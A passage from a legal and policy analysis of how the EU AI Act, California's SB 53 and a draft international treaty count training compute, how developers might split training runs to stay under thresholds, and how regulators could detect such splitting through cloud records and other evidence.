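| Who bears the duty | The provider, which puts the model on the EU market under its own name | Whoever trained the model or started training it, with most duties only for large developers | Governments, which must also stop companies under their jurisdiction |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^24 FLOP for a ban, 10^23 for a ban on further training of a finished model, 10^22 for prior approval |
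| What counts | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions | The original run and later modifications | Each training run |
| Period | From the first large training run, with no end date | Any later modification counts | The length of the run |
| Separate companies | Work on the provider's behalf counts; an outside company usually takes on duties only if it adds more than a third | Affiliates' revenue counts together in deciding who is a large developer | Chips that work together form one cluster, whoever owns them |
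| Sanction | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

### One model, one total

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

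The act gives little detail on how to calculate the cumulative amount of compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide more. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority, but the Commission relies on them when it enforces these obligations.

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its first large training run onward. All compute the provider uses to develop it from then on, before or after it goes on sale, counts toward one total, as does compute that another company uses on the provider's behalf.

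The 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model from earlier examples would exceed the EU threshold even without this rule, because each of its three stages uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold on its own. The rule matters for a model trained with a tenth of that compute. Each stage would use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the Commission would add the stages up to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

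If a developer trains a model to just under the threshold, sells it for six months and then trains it further, the EU also treats it as one model and adds all the training compute together. This total never resets, whereas banks restart their count of a customer's cash every business day and chemical sellers restart their counts every month.

A provider could therefore cross the threshold without starting a large project. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and updates it once a year with another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The fourth update brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the threshold only creates duties, and the provider can argue that its model does not pose the risks those duties are meant for, so the rule is less harsh on routine maintenance than it seems.

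### Which operations count

Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which can include much more than the operations that adjust its weights. For example, if a developer has an AI system write 100 texts, trains its model on the best 10 and keeps the texts private, it must count the compute used to write all 100. A developer that starts from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, must also count the compute that produced those weights.

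The Commission does not require providers to count the following:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behavior
- experiments that improved the model only by teaching the developer's staff something
- AI-written text that is publicly accessible
- the training of separate models that the developer used only to teach or score the new one

The exception for public text is practical, since a developer may not be able to tell which online texts an AI system wrote. The last exception is harder to reconcile with the general rule, because a model used to teach a new model contributes to what the new model can do. If a legislature tied a structuring offense to the EU total, the offense would have the same exceptions.

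Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of how precise the numbers are. Developers can train with less precise numbers to save time and memory, but this does not lower their count.

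### When the developer has to notify

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the first large training run begins. They must notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25, and otherwise keep track of the total for as long as they develop the model.

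A developer that plans all three stages from the start therefore has to notify before it finishes the first. A developer that decides on the last stage only after seeing the results of the earlier ones has two weeks from when it knows the total will pass the threshold. The Commission has to establish when the developer knew, which is easier to prove than why it divided the work. An email setting out three stages would show that a notification was late, even if the engineers had a good reason for the stages.

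The notification must include the estimated compute and how the provider calculated it. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Existing or planned safety measures are not grounds for an exemption.

A developer that stays below the threshold may still face these duties. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This makes it less attractive to split training to keep the compute total down.

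A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for failing to notify. The alternative limit of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. It can fine the provider, normally a company, but not the executives who approved the training plan.

### When another company continues the training

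The Commission uses a different test when an outside company modifies a model independently. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. Many companies adapt others' published models, and most make only small changes.

As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. It chose a fraction because the same amount of new text takes more compute to process in a larger model. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for original models already subject to the stricter duties and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for others.

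Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it.

- Company B adds 3 × 10^24, or 37.5 percent. B becomes a provider. Since it also has to count the compute behind the weights it started from, its total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission.
- If B instead adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 31 percent, the modified model has still taken 1.05 × 10^25. But B has stayed below a third, so it is not normally a provider, and A's own model never reached the threshold.
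- Company C then takes B's version and adds another 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.25 × 10^25. C has added 25 percent of A's compute, or 19 percent of the compute behind B's version, so it is below a third by either measure.

In the last two cases, the final model exceeds the threshold, but it is unclear whether any company has to notify. The guidelines have no rule for adding up different companies' modifications when each is below a third.

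The answer would change if the companies were working together. If B and C acted on A's behalf, their compute would count toward A's total. If the three had formed a consortium to develop the model, its coordinator would usually be the provider. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. These tests can achieve much of what a common control rule would. They depend on the arrangement between the companies and don't require proof that the companies wanted to avoid the threshold.

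If the companies really are independent, the Commission has less to rely on. The one-third threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could decide that C's changes were significant even though they fell below it. It could also designate the model based on its capabilities. Either way, it would first have to notice the model.

The one-third rule protects small firms that add a little training to someone else's published model. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third, and said it might change its approach as companies used more compute to modify models.

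The rule allows larger modifications to very large models. An outside company could add almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the 1.2 × 10^26 model without becoming a provider under the guide, which is nearly four times the amount that would make a newly trained model subject to the stricter duties. The company that trained the original already has those duties for its own version, but the Commission accepts that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of a modification above one third. It is hard to see why the risks would be easy to foresee just below that point.

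### California's count

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model, often with chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.

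The three-stage model is therefore over the threshold in California, at 1.2 × 10^26. So is the model that its developer trained to 9.9 × 10^25 and extended six months later with another 3 × 10^25. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't lower its total by changing the number format.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the duties apply to any company that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. Most apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward this figure. A company with $2 billion in revenue could not avoid the heavier duties by giving the work to a new subsidiary that earns nothing. This rule does not settle whose compute counts when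 unaffiliated companies train the same model in turn.

Changes to the bill cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the new maximum would be 1 percent of the training cost. A developer deciding whether to hide the connection between its training stages would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

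Another change removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. This could matter for split training, because a contractor who moves weights from one job to the next may be among the few people who know that the jobs are parts of the same training run.

Earlier, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold, which ended in January 2025, without specifying whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered any model that a developer made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version added a minimum cost of $10 million for the fine-tuning. SB 53 sets no minimum size for the modifications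 included in its cumulative total, but they must be material.

### Proposals to adjust the total

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommended that the United States count fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The paper estimated that fine-tuning with 14.4 percent of the original compute raises a model's performance by about 2 percent, which is statistically significant.

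The 15 percent threshold determines whether later training counts at all, while the Commission's one-third threshold helps determine which company is responsible. A 15 percent rule would spare developers from tracking every small adjustment, but some models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total would not be covered. For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with 1.2 × 10^25, or 13 percent of the original amount. The total would be 1.02 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count. Under SB 53, it would count if it were a material modification.

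A legislature that adopted the 15 percent rule would also have to specify whether it applies to each round of fine-tuning or to all rounds combined. If it applied to each round, a developer could add any amount of compute in small enough rounds, so the rule would create a new reason to split training.

Pistillo and Villalobos also wanted regulators in the United States and the EU to adjust the total when a developer saves compute by building on an existing model. They proposed the following allowances:

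- for a model that reuses what an earlier model learned, a saving of up to about tenfold
- for a model made by enlarging an earlier one, a saving of 20 to 76 percent

Under the first allowance, regulators could treat a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^26. The adjusted total would better reflect what the model can do, but it would be much less certain. For example, an enlarged model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 6.3 × 10^25 if the saving were 20 percent, well below the threshold of 10^26, but as 2.1 × 10^26, about twice the threshold, if the saving were 76 percent.

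They acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and they call for more research. An adjusted total may still help a regulator decide which models to examine, but it would be a poor basis for punishment because a developer could not know in advance whether it would exceed the threshold.

Their last proposal is to consider inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers questions, since more of it can make up for less training. Regulators would find this difficult to combine with early notification, because how much compute a model uses after release depends partly on its customers, and a developer cannot report that before training begins.

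### A treaty that limits each run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty with far stricter limits. They believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building such AI until developers could do so safely.

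Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. It also bans post-training runs (further training after a model's main training) above 10^23 FLOP. Governments must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. Smaller runs need no approval.

The draft treaty defines FLOP as the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision called FP16, whichever is higher. As in the EU, a developer would not lower its compute count by using less precise numbers.

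The treaty's definition of a training run covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters," including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the treaty's limits apply to each run, and neither Article IV nor the notes on it contain a rule for adding successive runs together.

Suppose a developer wants a model that takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it in three stages of 4 × 10^23. There are at least three ways to read the treaty:

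- The stages are one computational process, so the run is over the limit and banned.
- Each stage is a run of its own and below 10^24, so none is banned.
- The second and third stages are post-training, so each is four times over the lower limit and banned.

The text gives some support to the last reading, because it defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training. But Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they meant the lower limit for models that already existed when the treaty took effect. They chose it because the weights of many large models were already public and could not be recalled. A sentence requiring governments to count all earlier training of the same weights would remove the doubt for new models. Older models would need an exception, since many started above 10^24.

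The treaty would probably stop this developer anyway. Each stage is 40 times larger than a run that needs no approval, so the government would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the stage in writing, and the coalition could ask for saved copies of the model. An inspector who saw that a new run started from last month's weights could refuse to approve it.

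To avoid needing any approval, the developer would have to divide the work into at least 120 runs. The treaty also limits the chips it could use without monitoring, because any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so training this model on them would take almost two and a half years.

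Because inspectors review each large run in advance, they can catch connections that the treaty's wording doesn't cover. A legislature that adopted the limits without the inspectors would have to rely on the wording alone.

### Rules for chips and evasion

The treaty is clearer about distributed training than about staged training. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines are fast enough, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together." If a developer put ten H100s in each of two buildings and used them all for the same training run, the chips would form a cluster of 20 and need monitoring. The definition does not depend on who owns the chips, so splitting them between two companies would make no difference.

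However, this rule adds up hardware and does not link a training run to one that finished earlier. Developers can train in stages on the same monitored chips, so the treaty is least explicit about the form of splitting that would be easiest for them.

Article V contains the treaty's closest counterpart to a ban on structuring. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade" the duty to put large clusters in monitored facilities. They may leave smaller groups of chips outside those facilities only if nobody rotates the chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Like the American ban on splitting cash transactions, Article V depends on the purpose of the split. However, it binds governments rather than individuals, and it covers splitting up chips rather than training.

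Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research on training methods designed specifically to evade the compute limits. Governments would have to punish people in their countries who did restricted research. A researcher could therefore face a penalty for developing a new way around the limits, but the treaty has no equivalent clause for a developer that splits a training run by ordinary means.

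The articles on enforcement don't add runs together either. Article X prohibits governments from hiding activities from each other's satellites and other surveillance, and protects people who report evasion of the coalition's checks. Article XI lets any member government question another about a possible violation. The government questioned has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. That is very little time to reconstruct the history of a model trained in many stages, unless the developer has kept good records.

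### Presuming the worst

A developer's purpose still matters in the treaty because governments may use force against projects that aim to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues don't make governments prove that aim when a project exceeds the limits in Article IV without authorization. Article II requires governments to assume that such a project is trying to create superintelligence, and it does not mention any way to rebut the assumption.

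Article XII allows a member government to respond to credible evidence of such a project with "protective actions," including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The coalition's executive council, initially the United States and China, would review each action afterward.

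The presumption concerns the aim of creating superintelligence, not the aim of evading a threshold. It also applies only after someone has broken a limit, so it doesn't help decide whether three stages of 4 × 10^23 amount to a violation. The developer has done nothing wrong if they count as three approved runs, but if they count as one, the treaty presumes that it wants to build superintelligence, and other countries may eventually be entitled to bomb its data center. The EU can leave difficult cases to the Commission's judgment because the worst outcome for a provider is a fine or an order to withdraw its model, but a treaty that permits military strikes needs a much clearer definition of a run.

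The presumption is defensible between governments because they may have little time to act, and a government that secretly allowed a banned project would have good reason to lie about the project's purpose. A developer that needs a larger run for a safe use, such as medical technology, can ask the coalition for an exemption beforehand.

The same presumption would be much harder to justify in a criminal trial. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity, but they do not propose using the presumption to prove such a charge. If a court used it that way, it could convict a researcher of a crime against humanity because a training run was too large. Under Australia's structuring law, a defendant can at least try to prove that he had another purpose.

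## Finding split training in cloud providers' records

A regulator can only add up the training stages it knows about. The EU and California rely on developers to report their own compute totals, and a developer that split a run to avoid a duty is unlikely to report the combined total. But cloud providers also have records of the work, much as banks have records of deposits. Seferis and Fist propose a way to search those records for split training runs and conclude that it is probably practical. Their argument depends on five assumptions, some of which describe arrangements that don't fully exist yet.

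### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist assume the following:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to train the most advanced models.
- Providers can record how many chips each job uses and for how long, how fast data moves between the machines, and how much data enters or leaves, all without looking at the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, with a code in place of the customer's name.
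- Customers want to finish training a new model within about 18 months.

The assumption about records is the safest. Providers already collect most of this information to bill customers and maintain their equipment.

The assumption about sharing is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers share such information only partially today, and they expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Heim and colleagues name nine of the largest data center operators. Three of them (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) are Chinese, and an American regulator probably could not count on their reports. Providers would also have to use matching customer codes, or nobody could tell that jobs at two providers belonged to the same customer.

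Some of the nine, such as Google and Meta, train advanced models themselves. Heim and colleagues want the law to treat a company's use of its own data centers like a sale to an outside customer, so the company can't avoid oversight by calling the work internal. That would close a gap, but the regulator would again depend on figures from the company it is supposed to check.

Because of the assumption about time, Seferis and Fist count their method as a success if it forces an evader to spend three years or more on training. They consider that "effectively safe" because other developers would have moved far ahead by then, and they don't claim that the method would stop every evader. This is a sensible goal for a regulator worried about the most advanced models, but it is less suitable for a criminal offense, since a developer that evades the threshold slowly still breaks the law.

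### Sorting jobs and adding them up

The method begins by separating jobs that might be AI training from those that are not. If a customer declares a job to be training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with preset limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as "potentially training." The provider disregards jobs below all three.

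For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a sorting limit of 10^24. The limit has to be much lower than the threshold because it is meant to find pieces of a larger run, and they would rather include too many jobs than miss a relevant one.

For each customer, the provider or regulator then adds up the compute used by the jobs that remain after sorting. It adds together jobs that ran one after another. It also adds together jobs that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because the parallel parts of a training run have to send each other updates. It then combines the successive and parallel jobs. If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold, it labels the customer "to-be-inspected."

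The developer that trains its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model in three stages uses 4 × 10^25 operations per stage, 40 times the sorting limit, on tens of thousands of closely connected chips. All three stages would therefore count as training even if the developer declared nothing. The first two total 8 × 10^25, which is below the legal threshold. The third brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it, so the customer needs inspecting. Because the method includes jobs that customers have booked but not started, the regulator could learn that the total would cross the threshold before the third stage began.

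For this to work, the records have to include the earlier stages. The method's formal description lists only jobs that are running or booked, so a law based on it should also count finished jobs and specify how long providers must keep their records. In the earlier example of a model that its developer sold for six months before training it further, a provider that deleted its records after 90 days would have no record of the earlier training to add to the total.

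The method also tests speed, which makes it much broader than a simple sum. It flags a customer whose combined jobs run fast enough to reach the legal threshold within three to four years, even if the customer stops long before then. About 3,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10^26 operations in three years, by the same estimate that gave 38,000 chips for 90 days. If the three-stage run takes 90 days in all, its first stage runs almost 15 times as fast as those 3,100 chips would and would be flagged on its own.

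A company that rented 4,000 H100s for two weeks would also be flagged, though it would use only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the legal threshold, and might never train anything again. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford training on this scale, and they assume that needless inspections would not cost much. A request for a short explanation costs little, but an order to stop the job while the regulator investigates could cost millions.

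### Unrelated models and separate companies

The method does not check whether successive jobs trained the same model. Suppose a company trains a language model with 6 × 10^25 operations in the spring and an unrelated weather prediction model with 5 × 10^25 in the autumn. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company gets the same label as a developer that split one run in two. If the company had trained the two models at the same time, the method would not have added them, because the jobs would have had no reason to exchange data. If a legislature used this total as its legal definition of a training run, the company would be breaking the law even though each model is lawful on its own.

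A provider usually cannot tell by itself whether separate jobs belong to one training run. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can estimate a job's type and size from basic technical data, but they cannot verify its details without access to the customer's code and data. The developer, however, can easily show which saved weights each job started from. A regulator could ask for this first, and the company with the weather model could answer fully.

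The other limit is that the method can't connect separate companies training the same model. It starts from one customer's identity, so it can combine accounts only if the provider or regulator already knows that they belong to the same customer. If three companies each train the model for one stage, the method gives each a total of 4 × 10^25. The speed test may flag all three, but only as separate cases.

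Information about ownership would help if one company owned the others, but not if three independent companies had agreed to pass the weights along. Treating companies as linked on weaker grounds, such as a shared investor, could add together the work of competitors. The law therefore needs a test of common control, and the regulator needs enough information to apply it before the calculation starts.

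### How well anyone can recognize training

Seferis and Fist make a reasoned case that detection is possible, but they did not test their method on real cloud data. They note that some providers have published job records, but that these are not representative of training the most advanced models. The paper therefore does not show how many split runs the method would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag.

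Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how accurately software can tell AI training from other computing work. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including AI training, the use of finished AI models, scientific simulations and video processing. The software used only physical readings such as power use, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It was 98.2 percent accurate. It missed about 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly labeled 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

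The false alarms matter more if most jobs are not training. In these tests, 867 of the 1,404 runs were training, a much larger share than a provider might see. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs and 100 of them are training. At the measured rates, the software would find 99 of the 100 but would also flag about 28 of the other 900, so more than a fifth of its flags would be wrong. A flag is good enough for deciding whom to ask about a job, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, even if a prosecutor only had to prove that the job was training.

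The software did worse when Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training in ways it had not been shown. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how the software worked, it recognized between 43 and 87 percent of the training. These results also depend on tamper-proof readings, and tampering is a greater concern when the developer owns the data center. The tests used machines with no more than eight chips, while the three-stage run would need tens of thousands.

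Software that recognized training more accurately would make the sums more reliable, because Seferis and Fist's method fails if a provider cannot tell what its machines are doing. But it does not link one job to another, so even a perfect version could confirm that all three stages were training without showing that they produced one model.

### Records that nobody puts together

Kryś and colleagues are more pessimistic about parallel training. They think a provider might notice it from how much data a group of machines exchanges and which IP addresses it contacts. But if the parts run at different providers, each provider sees only its own part, and detection becomes difficult unless the providers share information. Seferis and Fist assume that providers do share it. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer identification and monitoring was not advancing fast enough, though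 they were unsure how likely developers were to attempt this kind of splitting.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about institutions. With shared records and reliable identities, Seferis and Fist's approach could find many split runs. Without them, a provider could still find a customer that trained in stages on that provider's machines, which is the easiest way for a developer to split a run.

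Cloud records are less useful for work outside the large providers. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to estimate that large-scale training over many small sites is feasible at extra cost. As countermeasures, he favors chip tracking, whistleblower programs, limits on the computing power and memory of unregistered hardware, inspections, and ordinary intelligence and police work. Governments could also monitor smaller groups of chips, but this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive, according to *The Closing Window*.

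Finding a site would not necessarily prove an offense. Rahman points out that a regulator might be unable to show that the site was part of a larger run. A prosecutor would then have the same difficulty as the prosecutors in *Lang*, where each charge described a single small transaction and left out the larger amount.

### Customer identification in the United States

Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already must verify their customers' identities. The US government has proposed such a requirement for foreign customers but does not appear to have finalized it.

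The proposal goes back to January 2021, when President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 extended this requirement to foreign resellers of American cloud services and also required reports on AI training, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024.

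Under the proposal, providers and their foreign resellers would have to set up programs to identify foreign customers. American providers would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of large AI models that someone could use for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. The executive order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement is no longer in force.

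A final rule would still not cover an American developer that rented chips from an American provider. Heim and colleagues recommended that providers also record and verify domestic customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Without such records, an offense that depended on cloud records would be easiest to enforce against foreigners.

Export law has moved faster, but for a different purpose. A January 2026 BIS rule allows some chip exports to China if the recipient uses "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized users from renting the chips remotely. A broader rule issued in November requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing capacity to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent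 companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions.

The November rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public comment period does not delay it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules and had supported a bill that would expand its authority.

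Parts of the rule could still be useful models for finding split training:

- The limit applies to the total capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Dividing the chips among several connected buildings therefore makes no difference.
- The rule applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country and to computing that they get through an intermediary. This is the kind of information about ownership that Seferis and Fist's method needs.
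- Suppliers have to collect and keep records of how the data center checks its customers.

The rule measures the capacity that a company can use, which is 12 million units on a scale that export law uses for chips, rather than the operations used to train a model. It also does not require data centers to identify customers in general, because it concerns whether they come from restricted countries.

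Under the rule, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data center won't give details about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Even without a refusal, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These are reasonable grounds for withholding a shipment until someone answers, but a criminal court should not treat a cloud provider's silence as proof that its customer split a training run to evade the law.

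### From a flag to evidence of purpose

"To-be-inspected" accurately describes what a flag can justify. A flag shows that a customer used a lot of computing power in jobs that may belong together, and many lawful projects would look the same. The regulator could reasonably ask the developer what it trained and order it to preserve its records. The IRS's seizures from shopkeepers show the danger of acting on a pattern before asking for an explanation.

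If the answer is unsatisfactory, the regulator needs evidence that connects the jobs and evidence that shows why the developer divided them. Providers' usage records do not contain either kind.

| Evidence | Where investigators could get it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Cloud providers | How much computing each account used, and when |
| Checkpoint transfers, meaning copies of saved weights moved between jobs | Storage logs and the files themselves | Whether one job continued training the model from another |
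| Contracts | The developer, its partners and its providers | Who decided what to train and who keeps the finished weights |
| Payments | Banks and company accounts | Whether one company paid for work done in another's name |
| Internal messages | The developer | Why its staff divided the work |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Which jobs belong together, and what managers said about them |

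Records of checkpoint transfers would fill the largest gap in the method. The spring and autumn jobs trained one model if the autumn job started from the spring job's weights, and probably separate models if it started from scratch. Contracts and payments could connect companies that have no common owner, as they did when Canon paid for a business whose voting shares another company held. Together, this evidence might be enough to apply an aggregation rule, which only requires establishing which compute counts toward the total.

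Records showing that a training run was split would not be enough to prove a structuring offense, because a developer that trained in stages for lack of electricity would have the same checkpoints and might have similar contracts. A contract could still be strong evidence if it required each company to stop just below the threshold and nobody could give a technical reason. Usually, though, the best evidence of purpose would be a message or a witness explaining why the developer chose to split the run.

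Whistleblowers can also reveal that jobs are connected before anyone flags the jobs as suspicious. A law against split training should protect whistleblowers, including employees of the cloud providers and the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out.

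## Lawful distributed and staged training, and ways to protect it

Volunteers, universities and large companies often divide training for reasons unrelated to the law, and their projects can look like compute structuring in a cloud provider's records. The volunteer and academic projects are too small to reach the thresholds in the EU or California, but one academic run is larger than the draft treaty would allow. A legislature can protect honest developers in several ways, though evaders could exploit each one.

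### Training by volunteers

Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 on graphics cards on several continents, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At its peak, the run used 112 H100 chips in 14 groups of machines, and only approved participants could join.

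*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with the hardware could join. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. At least 70 participants contributed, each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Software scored their updates, used up to 20 in each round and rewarded the people who sent them. The organizers wanted to show that people could train a large model together without paying for a huge data center.

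*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines trained the model Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The paper is named after the training system and is unrelated to the database of AI laws. Most contributors used consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each held only some of the model's layers, so no participant ever had the whole model. Training the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

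All three projects spread the work among many owners who each did a small share, and in the two open runs some of those owners may be hard to identify. The projects also sacrificed efficiency, which was the evidence the court relied on most in *MacPherson*. The Pluralis run was 63 percent as efficient as a comparable run in a data center. But the contributors had no data center, so the lost efficiency is weak evidence of their purpose.

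Each of the three projects' runs is below every threshold in force, so there was no report to evade, as with the $2,000 in the Senate committee's example. Even Covenant-72B used about 5 percent of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Its organizers also published their plans, which someone trying to hide the total would be unlikely to do. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a project update released during training, gave the model's size and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, and described a system that keeps time-stamped records of contributions.

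### Several sites or several clouds

Large developers link data centers mainly because one site may not have enough power, cooling or space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google has introduced a network called Virgo to make a whole campus work as a single system. Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for linking sites farther apart.

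Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical future model with 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion training tokens, which would take about 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP to train. If a developer divided this equally among ten sites, each would perform 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 48 times California's threshold, so the split would not evade it.

The 1.2 × 10^26 model from earlier examples is harder to defend as lawful, because dividing its training among three sites leaves each site below the 10^26 threshold. The developer could show that no single site had enough electricity, preferably with a contract or a utility's letter that predates the training plan. It could also tell the regulator the total compute.

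Some developers rent from several cloud providers to save money. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 2026 training run for which Macrocosmos separately rented 48 chips from several providers, in five American data centers, for as little as $1.25 an hour each. Using several providers and renting in small amounts are typical signs of structuring, but the run took only about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The model had 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost.

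A large developer may have to use several clouds because chips are scarce. Suppose it needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but no provider will rent it more than 13,000. It rents from three, and each sees about a third of the work. The providers' usage records would look the same if the developer had split the work to evade the threshold. The best evidence in its favor would be its original requests for all 38,000 chips and the providers' refusals.

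### Training in stages and building on others' models

Developers routinely train in stages. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the open research project Marin first trained its Snowball model on 10 trillion tokens and then taught it further skills. Snowball has about 2 billion active parameters, so the first stage took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The later work needed different methods and data, which explains a gap between stages that could otherwise look suspicious. The project also published everything needed to reproduce the model.

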